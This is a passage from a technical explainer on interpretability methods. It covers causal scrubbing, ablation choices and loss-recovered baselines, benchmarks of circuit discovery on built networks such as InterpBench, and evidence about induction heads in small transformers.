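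Six inputs contributed to this run, counting the one that supplied the label. The input (8, 0, 4) only determined what A and B had to match. An ordinary network can't take six inputs at once, so the researchers describe the run on a "treeified" graph, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Replacing a component's activation is the same as changing every copy of the input that leads into it. The algorithm can follow one path at a time without building the tree.

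A and B both had to match the same input, so "yes" and "no" occur together as often as they do in the dataset. Apart from that, the algorithm makes the inputs as independent as possible. Redwood Research gives a proof that the result is the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one that preserves the normal combinations of features at each node of the interpretation.

In step 4, both of A's unimportant numbers came from the same random input. Sampling a separate input for each would be stricter, but the result would then depend on how finely the graph divides the model. For example, an attention layer treated as one node would use one random input, but splitting it into twelve heads wouldRequire twelve. The researchers also want the scrubbed inputs to stay somewhat realistic, and sampling every input independently would destroy correlations that the model may need.

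### The case for resampling

Causal scrubbing always takes its replacement activations from other inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making this method, resample ablation, a common alternative to mean ablation. When researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that its output carries no information about the current input that the behavior needs. The model may still need that output to stay within its usual range, and replacing it with enormous numbers would break most models. Resampling avoids this problem because an activation from a random input stays within the usual range but has no connection to the current input.

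Redwood Research makes three objections to zero and mean ablation:

- **Unrealistic activations.** If a component's activations form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle, where the model has never had to work.
- **Unpredictable effects on the score.** Suppose a model happens to predict higher values when an irrelevant component is at its mean. On data where the model usually guesses too high, ablation makes the component look useful. On data where the model guesses too low, ablation makes it look harmful.
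- **Loss of variation.** Suppose a model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but training with dropout has given it a backup, M3, that takes over when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean is also zero, either ablation activates the backup and M2 seems to do nothing. Resampling M2 instead gives the model a misleading signal, and performance drops.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend mean ablation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They fixed each activation outside the circuit at its mean over the training data.

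They argue that unrealistic activations matter only if the circuit depends on nodes that are supposed to be irrelevant, and that such activations should then lower the score much more often than they raise it. Mean ablation would therefore rarely make a circuit look better than it is. To reduce the risk from lost variation, they also ablate the circuit itself and check that the model can no longer do the task.

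That extra check might not catch the dropout problem. A circuit of M1 and M3 would work well with M2 set to its mean, and ablating M1 and M3 would probably break the model. The circuit would then pass both tests even though it omits M2, which the model normally uses.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing. In early experiments, they found it much harder to get good results when they replaced irrelevant nodes with random values from the training data rather than with the mean. They also tested whether the exact strength of a node's activation mattered by allowing each node only two values. The circuits kept working on only some tasks.

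They also give an example of how resampling can miss information that stays constant. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, and both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations only within a pair never changes the name, so it can't reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

To compare the scrubbed model with the original, Redwood Research uses the percentage of loss recovered:

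loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss) × 100.

A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if it raises the loss to the baseline. Like the percentage for logit differences, the score can exceed 100% or be negative.

For the baseline, the researchers shuffle the labels and compare each of the model's answers with the label of a random input. Causal scrubbing would give the same loss for the hypothesis that the model's answers have nothing to do with its inputs. This baseline is easy to beat because a confident model has a much higher loss on random labels than it would if it ignored the input and always gave the overall odds. The researchers chose it because they wanted to explain the model's guesses, including its confidence in them. They describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and say that it isn't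 very meaningful as a fraction.

### The parenthesis checker

The choice of baseline makes a large difference in one of causal scrubbing's first applications, which tested hypotheses about a transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. The string "())(" meets the first condition but not the second. On random strings, 26% of them balanced, the model was almost perfect, with a loss of 0.0003.

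They already had an account of how the model works, which they turned into three claims:

1. Three heads send the important information directly to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the counts are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 use only what they receive from the position of the first parenthesis. There, head 0.0 has recorded the overall proportion of opening parentheses, and the embedding shows which kind comes first.
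3. Head 2.1 uses the result of a separate nesting check at each position.

This table gives the results under resampling from the same random strings. The last column gives the formula's result with a different baseline, which assigns every string a 26% chance of being balanced.

| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered, 0% = shuffled labels (loss 4.30) | Loss recovered, 0% = constant guess (loss 0.573) |
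|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

The score falls as the claims become more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Redwood Research notes that a single run for all three claims combines up to 51 inputs, 42 of them for head 2.1 alone. That head responds to any sign of imbalance, so one misleading position among 42 can change its output to "unbalanced". The researchers concluded that their account was reasonably accurate but missed some of the routes information takes through the model or misidentified some of the features.

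One of the researchers later pointed out that the fully scrubbed model's loss of 1.22 is more than twice the 0.573 of a constant guess. He still thought the explanation was meaningful. The model is very confident, so scrubbing makes it confidently wrong on some strings, and each of these errors adds a lot to the loss. He expected that adjusting the scrubbed model's confidence would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess. A critic replied that nobody should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification.

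The accuracy figures partly support the researcher. Always answering "unbalanced" would give 74% accuracy, and the fully scrubbed model reaches 82%, so it keeps some real information about the strings. But it gets 18% of the strings wrong, while the original model almost never makes an error. "72% recovered" therefore makes the explanation sound more complete than it is.

The researchers also became less sure how to interpret the percentages in general. A few months after they published the method, one of them wrote that his biggest regret about the work was having thought he knew how. He suggested using the percentages to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

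### How a wrong hypothesis can score well

Redwood Research notes that a high score doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis is right. If two features always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't distinguish which one a component detects, because both lead to the same swaps. Features that usually occur together are also hard to separate. The researchers first tested claim 1 without the condition that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and this version recovered 88% of the loss from the shuffled-label baseline. Adding the condition raised the score to 93%, but the 88% score by itself didn't show that the original label was incomplete.

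The test can also be too strict or impossible to run, because it permits a swap only when two inputs match exactly on a feature. If a component tracks a continuous quantity such as temperature, it would be natural to swap inputs with nearly equal temperatures, but the algorithm doesn't allow this. The researchers experimented with a version that would allow near matches by making some swaps more likely than others, but they hadn't settled how to combine two such hypotheses. For very specific features, the dataset may contain no match at all. For example, probably only one text on the web has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions.

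Some omissions make the scrubbed model score higher than it should. Models often contain components that suppress a heuristic in cases where it would fail. If the dataset includes only cases where the heuristic works, those components can only hurt performance, and scrubbing them improves the score. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit are an example. The improvement can hide the loss from scrubbing a useful component that the hypothesis also omits.

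Swapping activations separately can also reduce noise. Suppose a model's answer has an error of +1 or −1, with equal chance, and the error is the sum of two equal halves that always have the same sign. The average squared error is 1. If a hypothesis allows each half to come from a different input, the halves cancel out half the time and the average squared error falls to 0.5. Something like this seems to have happened with the parenthesis checker. In an early version of claim 3, the researchers also replaced the output of one attention layer with random activations at each position. This should have made the test harder, but the loss recovered rose from 77% to 81%, again measured from the shuffled-label baseline.

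Running time is another limit. The algorithm visits a component once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The researchers had tried several times to fix this, but one of them doubted that a simpler procedure would work, because he saw no way to get a single number for a whole explanation without making all the swaps together.

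### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

A hypothesis can bring in information that the model doesn't have. Redwood Research shows this with a guessing game. The model receives a number and has to give the last bit of that number's hash, a scrambled version that the model can't compute. It can also answer "I don't know", which scores 0.

| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | What the model does | Its average score |
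|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | Guesses | 0.5 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | Answers "I don't know" | 0 |

The two modes are equally common, so the model averages 0.25. Suppose someone claims that the model outputs its guess in easy mode and the *correct answer* in hard mode. Under this hypothesis, a hard input whose correct answer is 1 is interchangeable with any other such input, and with any easy input on which the model guesses 1. Half the time the replacement is an easy input, so the scrubbed model answers 1 and earns 10 points. Its average in hard mode rises from 0 to 5. In easy mode it falls to 0.25, because half its guesses become "I don't know". Overall, the scrubbed model averages about 2.6, ten times the real model's score, because the hard-mode swaps are chosen using the correct answers.

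An overshoot this large would be obvious by itself, but a smaller overshoot in a larger hypothesis could offset a part that the researchers had failed to explain.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add details to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's addition permit it. If some addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something important. In the guessing game, the adversary would add that the mode matters. Hard inputs could then replace only other hard inputs, the model would go back to answering "I don't know", and its average would return to 0.25. An adversary could also add the inhibitory parts that a hypothesis had ignored, which would again lower the scrubbed model's performance.

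The researchers did not have a complete version of this procedure. An adversary may need to redraw the model's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original drawing, and the researchers knew of no general way to merge the two. This gap is serious because they rely heavily on redrawing when they write hypotheses in practice. The procedure might also produce explanations too complicated for people to understand, and they had no good way to reward specific hypotheses over vague ones. They suspect that no efficient test can reject every false explanation, and they treat a passing score as provisional evidence, which a later argument could overturn.

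### Interchange interventions

A separate line of research studies when a simple algorithm counts as an accurate simplification of a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Its main experimental tool, the interchange intervention, takes activations from other inputs, as causal scrubbing does. But researchers also make the corresponding change in the algorithm and check whether it gives the same output as the network.

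Geiger and colleagues use an example with four shapes, arranged in two pairs. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm first checks each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. Suppose the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. Suppose also that the second pair in a source input is two triangles. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses the source's result for the second pair, its answer changes to True. When researchers copy the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold that result from the source run into the base run, the network's answer should change to True too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such interventions on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues built a small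 network by hand to follow this algorithm, and the outputs matched every time.

Causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never changes the interpretation itself, and every swap it makes should leave the model's performance unchanged. Interchange interventions can therefore reject some hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts. Suppose someone claims that, in the earlier network that checks whether either of two numbers is greater than 3, A and B each store all three numbers and D gets the answer from A's copy. Under this hypothesis, only an identical input could supply a replacement for A or B, so causal scrubbing leaves them almost untouched and gives a perfect score. An interchange intervention exposes the error. We run the network on (1, 2, 2) but give A its activation from (1, 9, 2). If the hypothesis were true, D would receive the 9 from A and output True. But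 A checks only the first number, so the network still outputs False.

The two methods also treat errors differently, because interchange intervention accuracy compares outputs one run at a time, while loss recovered compares averages. Suppose that C checks whether the third number is greater than 3, and that D answers True if any of the three checks succeeds. The label still depends only on the first two numbers, so the model makes some mistakes. The hypothesis that C is unimportant to the model is false. But if the third number is unrelated to the first two, resampling C only moves the mistakes to different inputs and the average loss stays the same, so causal scrubbing gives the hypothesis a score of 100%. Interchange intervention accuracy counts an error whenever the network's answer differs from the algorithm's, as it does on (1, 2, 7). Redwood Research defends using averages by arguing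 that comparing individual outputs would require researchers to explain the model's noise as well as its successes.

Causal scrubbing can be a stricter test than interchange interventions because it treats each path separately. Suppose B outputs 51, where the last digit is the useful feature and the 50 is clutter. C rounds this down to 50, and D subtracts C's output from B's to get 1. A hypothesis that includes only B and D would pass every interchange intervention on B. If B's output becomes 30, C's becomes 30 too, and D correctly gets 0. Causal scrubbing instead gives C an activation from a random input, because the hypothesis leaves C out. If B outputs 51 while C outputs 30, D gets 21, and the hypothesis fails. For Geiger and colleagues' purposes, an algorithm that leaves out C can still be an accurate simplification, because C always adjusts to B. In causal scrubbing, leaving out C amounts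 to the false claim that its activation could come from any input.

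## Trials on networks whose mechanism is known

When a circuit scores badly in GPT-2 small, either the circuit or the test could be at fault, and nobody knows the model's true mechanism well enough to say which. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network, or just a small graph of calculations, whose mechanism they choose in advance. They can then check whether a test scores the right hypothesis better than wrong ones.

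### Twenty-four ways to add four digits

One group tested causal scrubbing on a known mechanism, using Redwood Research's code. They built a graph that takes four digits from 0 to 9 and adds them in a fixed order, ((*x*₀ + *x*₁) + *x*₂) + *x*₃. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added, and scrubbed the graph under each one with 10,000 resamples. The loss was the squared difference between the graph's answer and the correct sum. The intact graph makes no mistakes, so its loss is 0, and shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

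The true order kept the loss at 0. Swapping the first two digits made no real difference, since *x*₁ + *x*₀ equals *x*₀ + *x*₁. Other orders raised the loss, and hypotheses that got more intermediate sums wrong raised it more.

All 24 orders give the same total, so the test must have detected the intermediate steps. Suppose the hypothesis is that the graph starts by adding the first and third digits. On the input (4, 9, 6, 1) those digits add up to 10, so the hypothesis permits a swap with (3, 2, 7, 5), where they also add up to 10. But the graph actually starts by adding the first two digits, so the swap changes that sum from 13 to 5 and makes the final answer wrong by 8.

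### Hypotheses that predict the same behavior

The same researchers later found wrong hypotheses that causal scrubbing accepts. In one case, the graph takes digits *x*₀ and *x*₁ from 1 to 9, computes 1/*x*₀ and 1/*x*₁, and checks whether 1/*x*₀ is smaller. The hypothesis is that this part of the graph checks whether *x*₀ is greater than *x*₁. The graph never compares *x*₀ and *x*₁ directly, but the two calculations always agree on these inputs, and the scrubbed loss was 0.

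Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between extensionally equivalent functions, which give the same output for every input, if the hypothesis treats the whole calculation as one node. One of the method's developers replied that it can when the hypothesis is more detailed. If a model sorts a list by mergesort, the hypothesis "this part sorts the list" will pass, but one that sets out the steps of quicksort as separate nodes should fail. Another reader said that a hypothesis about a group of components makes a claim only about the group's output, and that researchers should write down where each group begins and ends.

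That is a fair defense of the test, but two calculations that agree on the test data may still disagree elsewhere. If the inputs above could be negative, the graph would output True for −2 and 3, because −1/2 is less than 1/3, while the hypothesis would predict False. Someone who took the perfect score as proof that the graph compares the inputs directly would therefore predict the wrong output.

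### Cancellation

The other failure is more serious because the hypothesis is wrong about the model's behavior even on the test data. It happens when scrubbing improves some answers and worsens others by the same amount, so the average loss doesn't change.

The researchers' more realistic example is a graph that adds up a list but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, with equal chance, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing therefore replaces it with the last number from a random input. Here are the four equally likely results when the other numbers are 4, 9 and 6:

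| Original last number | Replacement | Right answer | Scrubbed graph's answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |

The average error after scrubbing is 2, the same as before, while shuffled labels gave an average error of 6.0. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss, even though the swap changed the graph's answer half the time. This perfect score depends on the choice of loss, because with squared errors the average would rise from 4 to 6.

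Cancellation can occur only if the model makes mistakes, since a model with no errors can't improve on any input. The researchers therefore advise caution with models that do poorly on the task, and they recommend checking the loss on individual inputs. In the table, the error changes by 0, 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1, which reveals the cancellation.

Readers suggested related fixes, such as comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's. Causal scrubbing's developers object, as they do to interchange interventions, that researchers would then have to explain the model's noise and any heuristic that sometimes changes the answer without affecting average performance. The right measure depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's performance or all of its behavior, and the developers disagreed among themselves about this.

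Another proposal is to choose the permitted swaps that give the hypothesis the worst score. In the example above, always using 1 as the replacement gives errors of 2 and 4, an average of 3, and exposes the false hypothesis. An adversary who could only add details to the hypothesis could not expose it, because within any group of interchangeable inputs, random swaps from 1 to −1 are as common as swaps from −1 to 1, so the average error stays at 2. A worst-case score may, however, be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

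These graphs are tiny and the researchers designed them to cause trouble. They made no claim about how often cancellation occurs in trained networks.

### Compiled transformers and the missing edge

To get a network closer to a language model, researchers can write a program and convert it into transformer weights. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. The aim was to let researchers try their methods on models they fully understand.

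People can disagree about the right circuit even when the mechanism is known. The compiled model that tracks the proportion of "x" characters has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the input, the first MLP layer, the second head and the output. The disagreement is over whether the circuit should include the edge from the input to the second head. This edge carries the position information discussed earlier, which zero ablation destroys and resample ablation preserves.

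The paper that introduced ACDC, a search method that tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, counted this edge as part of the true circuit, which is correct under zero ablation. But ACDC and the two methods it was compared with all used or approximated resample ablation, which gave no grounds for keeping the edge. All three therefore appeared to miss part of the true circuit.

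Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison on this model and on one that reverses a sequence. They changed the two rival methods to score edges, as ACDC does, and defined the true circuit as the edges that matter under resample ablation. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly, so the earlier poor results were at least partly due to the circuit originally treated as correct. Even with the model's source code, someone had to decide whether working out a token's position was part of the task.

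### Training a network to contain a circuit

Compiled transformers are poor stand-ins for trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, they use only hard attention, which selects tokens outright instead of giving them graded weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used compiled models as templates for more natural ones. They assigned each component of the compiled model to a component of a new, larger transformer, then trained the new one with three penalties:

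1. Resample a component in the compiled model and its partner in the new model, using the same pair of inputs. Penalize the new model if the two outputs differ.
2. Resample a component of the new model that has no partner. Penalize the model if it no longer gives the right answer.
3. Run the new model without any intervention and penalize wrong answers.

Gupta and colleagues added the second penalty to an existing method. Without it, a network could pass the other two checks while components outside the intended circuit still contributed to its output, and the researchers found that this happened.

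The collection has 86 networks. 85 of the circuits come from programs, and the last is a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The networks are more like ordinary ones than the compiled models are. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at various thresholds, mean-ablated whatever it excluded from the circuit, and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies and those of normally trained networks was 0.80 for the new networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

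The circuits in these networks are not completely certain. Training constrained whole heads and MLP layers, so it didn't fix how a head divides its work among queries, keys and values. Gupta and colleagues also ablated components outside the circuit one at a time. In the 16 main networks, resampling or mean ablation almost never changed the output, but zero ablation sometimes did. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing symbols, setting a component outside the circuit to zero changed a median of 75% of outputs.

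### True circuits with poor faithfulness

Gupta and colleagues then ablated everything outside the true circuit at once, which is the usual faithfulness test. This table gives the percentage of outputs that matched the intact network's. For the two numerical tasks, outputs within 0.05 of each other counted as a match.

| Task | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (numerical) | 0% | 13% |
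| Opening minus closing symbols (numerical) | 53% | 25% |
| Copy the input | 63% | 63% |
| Remove consecutive repeats | 83% | 53% |
| Detect spam keywords | 100% | 99.5% |
| Label emojis positive, negative or neutral | 100% | 100% |

Even exactly the right circuit for the first task scores 0% under mean ablation, partly because the tolerance is strict. The score rises to 84% if answers within 0.25 count as the same, though 0.25 is a large error for a fraction. Gupta and colleagues also point out that ablating many components together can push the remaining ones outside their usual range. During training they had resampled components outside the circuit only one at a time, which did not rule out joint effects. For the 69 networks they added later, they resampled about half of these components together, partly to stop the networks from learning backups.

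Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness ranks circuits correctly by quality. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions of the same size by replacing between one component and 75% of the components with ones from outside the circuit. They scored faithfulness by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the intact network's on 100 inputs. They measured quality as the percentage of the network's answers that the circuit reproduced on 100 other inputs under resample ablation.

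One test used a network that swaps neighboring items in a list, and compared its known circuit with altered versions. When faithfulness was measured with zero ablation, the altered circuit scored higher than the known one in 72% of comparisons. Those higher-scoring altered circuits reproduced, on average, 61 percentage points fewer of the network's answers than the known circuit did. With resample ablation, the altered circuit scored higher in only 1% of comparisons.

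The contrast arises partly because the standard of quality also uses resample ablation. Mistakes under resampling were also usually small. When Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with each other, they found 4,787 wrong choices under resampling. In half of these, the chosen circuit was worse by about half a percentage point or less, but in 1,138 it was worse by at least five points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to context distortion. Ablating the rest of the network changes the inputs to the circuit's components, and this may disrupt a circuit close to the real mechanism more than one further from it. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ordered pairs, from InterpBench and from ordinary models, and restored some of the intact model's signals. This corrected the order in 96 pairs, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search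 allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, but a correction counted only if it also held on new inputs. The same distortion could help explain why true circuits did so badly in the table above.

### Which search methods find the known circuit

Researchers can also use known circuits to test how well an automated search finds the right edges. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that the search ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5.

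On the 16 main InterpBench networks, ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge without running a separate experiment for each one, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging over several steps. Plain EAP did badly, but this may be due more to how Gupta and colleagues built the networks than to EAP itself. They found that the networks' gradients were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to near perfection.

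Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and found that it was less varied than its size suggests. Of the 84 program-based networks they considered, they excluded 48 that had the same circuits as eight others, and one that was defective. They also trained networks from 30 more programs but kept only eight, as most of the rest failed to reproduce their program's behavior.

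They reran the search methods on 16 networks with distinct circuits, replacing excluded signals with ones from an altered input. The last two columns of this table show results when each search is limited to a circuit no larger than the true one. All figures are medians.

| Search method | AUROC | Chosen edges that are in the true circuit | True circuit's edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.98 | 71% | 56% |
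| EAP-IG | 0.98 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.96 | 60% | 59% |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.86 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.85 | 50% | 36% |

The best methods missed about two-fifths of the circuit despite an AUROC of 0.98. This can happen because true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of a network's edges. In a network with 262 edges, 15 of them in the circuit, a search might rank ten wrong edges first and then all 15 right ones. Each right edge would still rank above 237 of the 247 wrong ones, so the AUROC would be 0.96, but only five of the top 15 edges would belong to the circuit.

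Comparing circuits with the known mechanisms also shows that matching a network's behavior more closely does not guarantee a more accurate circuit. The edge version of Subnetwork Probing learns which edges it can drop while preserving the model's behavior. It found fewer of the true edges than EAP did, but its circuits behaved more like the full network. On a scale where 0% is the network with every edge ablated and 100% is a match with the full network, its score was about 5 percentage points from 100%, compared with 17 for EAP, averaged over ten circuit sizes and the 16 networks.

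### From built networks to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each runs only one algorithm, while a language model handles many tasks at once. They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results on a large model.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that covers both kinds of network, gives some reason to doubt this. It trained a network with a known indirect-object circuit and ran the same search methods on that network and on ordinary models doing the same task. Because the correct circuit isn't known for ordinary models, it measured the gap between the circuits' logit differences and the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes. It replaced activations outside the circuit with ones from a paired prompt that has a different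 answer. The gap is scaled so that 0 is a match with the full model and 1 is the gap for a model with everything ablated.

| Search method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: gap (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ablating each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

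Measuring each edge's effect directly did worse than random scores on the known circuit but had the smallest gap on GPT-2 small. *MIB* suggests that the method may have done worse because it used fewer examples and tested edges separately when their effects combine. A method that fails on a built network can still find faithful circuits in ordinary ones, though the columns measure different things and a small gap doesn't prove that a method found GPT-2's real mechanism.

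Ordinary models also seem to spread a computation over more components. In InterpBench's indirect-object network, resampling any one component of the circuit changed at least 48% of answers, while resampling one outside it changed at most 0.1%, a gap that makes the circuit easy to recognize. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 small, using the circuit from Wang and colleagues and leaving out the first MLP layer. The averages were much closer, at 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for the others, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some of the circuit's heads.

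Geng and colleagues found a similar difference when they compared circuits from automated searches. On four tasks in ordinary pretrained models, the worse of two circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 18% of pairs under resample ablation, 28% under mean ablation and 41% under zero ablation. On the InterpBench networks, the figures were 9%, 12% and 29%. The tasks and circuits also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ordinary training, but it gives no sign that faithfulness is more reliable outside the built networks.

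## What the tests found about induction heads

Induction heads appear by themselves when researchers train ordinary transformers, and they have become the standard example of a circuit in a language model. They also have a reputation for explaining how language models learn from their prompts. That reputation combines three separate claims:

1. Certain heads show the induction attention pattern, which means that they attend to the token that followed the current token last time.
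2. These heads work by the simple two-step mechanism, which relies on a previous-token head.
3. These heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better.

The evidence for the attention pattern is strong. The two-step mechanism does not fully explain even a tiny model, and the importance of induction heads for in-context learning depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

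### The attention pattern

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They scored each head on repeated random tokens for prefix matching (how strongly it shows the induction attention pattern) and copying (how much it raises the logit of the token it attends to). Random text is useful because a model can predict it only by noticing the repetition. Heads with high scores formed in every model with more than one layer. An outside researcher applied the same criterion to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

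Heads that pass this test can do different things on ordinary text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps with translation. When a sentence is repeated in another language, the head attends to the word in the earlier version that corresponds to the next word, even when English, French and German order the words differently. Another head recognizes categories. At the end of a line such as "January bird", it attends mostly to earlier lines that also have a month followed by an animal, such as "April fish", and not to "grey bird", which shares only the word "bird". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the right positions.

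The researchers suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general rule of finding something similar earlier in the text and continuing in the same way. However, the translation head's copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies text literally, so it only weakly meets the copying half of the definition of an induction head.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* draws a more cautious conclusion from such cases, which is that a head might do something complicated with natural text and fall back on induction only because random tokens contain no other pattern it can use. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both scores, and so are induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. All four are induction heads by the behavioral definition, although the two pairs do different jobs in the circuit.

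Induction scores can also miss heads that use context. The same researcher and colleagues replaced the distant part of individual heads' input with text from a random document and measured how much worse the model's predictions got. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the distant text but had low induction scores. The researchers didn't know what these heads were doing.

Even heads that clearly do induction differ in what they attend to when the current token has appeared several times before. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence, while others attend more to the token that followed the first. For some heads, attention also depends on which tokens came before.

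*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. The researchers insert a head's output into a new context and check which tokens become more likely. If only the next token becomes more likely, the head is copying tokens. If the token after that also becomes more likely, the head probably carries a representation of the entire word. For "Dursley", a word-copying head would make "urs" and "ley" more likely as well as "D".

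### The same pattern from another mechanism

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that don't need a previous-token head. Suppose the first "urs" is at position 12 and "ley" is at 13. When the model reaches the second "urs", an earlier head attends to the first one and copies its position, 12. The induction head then shifts this by one and attends to position 13. The result is the same as in the standard account, but the earlier head supplies a position to the induction head's query instead of a token to its key.

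The evidence for the two-step mechanism came mainly from small attention-only models, where researchers could trace it through the weights. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. But *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that many readers combined the mechanism found in small models with the importance attributed to induction heads in large ones, and concluded that researchers knew how these heads work in large language models.

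An early check by a Redwood Research scientist, which Olsson and colleagues published with their own results, suggested that the account had gaps even in small models. The scientist replaced a head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much this recovered of the loss difference between ablating the head (0%) and leaving the model intact (100%). In two-layer attention-only models, making the previous-token head always attend exactly one token back recovered 99%. Making the induction head attend only to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

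The previous-token head behaved almost exactly like a head that attends only to the previous token, but the induction head did more than follow the simple induction rule. Each replacement changed only one attention pattern, so the other first-layer heads could still influence everything else. Causal scrubbing could test the whole explanation at once.

### Scrubbing the simple account

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to the two-layer attention-only model from the Dursley example. The model's induction heads are 1.5 and 1.6, and its previous-token head is 0.0.

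The researchers tested the model on 300-token sequences of web text from OpenWebText, but measured its loss only after certain tokens. To choose them, they compared two simple ways to predict the next token. One used only how often each token follows the current one in general. The other adjusted those odds according to what had followed the current token earlier in the same text. The researchers selected the tokens after which the second method did better on average. They did not check whether induction would help in each particular passage, so the test data still included cases where it would fail.

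The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on another sequence, the loss rose to 0.213. They used this difference of 0.053 as their scale, so 0% means a loss of 0.213 and 100% means a loss of 0.160.

This baseline is much more demanding than the shuffled labels in the parenthesis experiment. If shuffling the labels here gave a loss of 4, an invented but reasonable figure, ablating both induction heads would still leave the model at about 99% on that scale, and any hypothesis about them would score well. The narrower scale used here measures only what the induction heads contribute.

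The simple account includes a separate claim about each of the induction heads' three inputs. To test these claims, the researchers paired each passage with one other sequence and took the replacement activations from that sequence in every experiment, which reduced random differences between results.

- **Values** should come only from the token embeddings. Replacing what the first-layer heads add to the values left 90% of the loss recovered.
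- **Keys** should come only from the previous-token head. The researchers tested its label too. They kept only the information it takes from the token immediately before, and used its attention weights from the other sequence. This recovered 79%.
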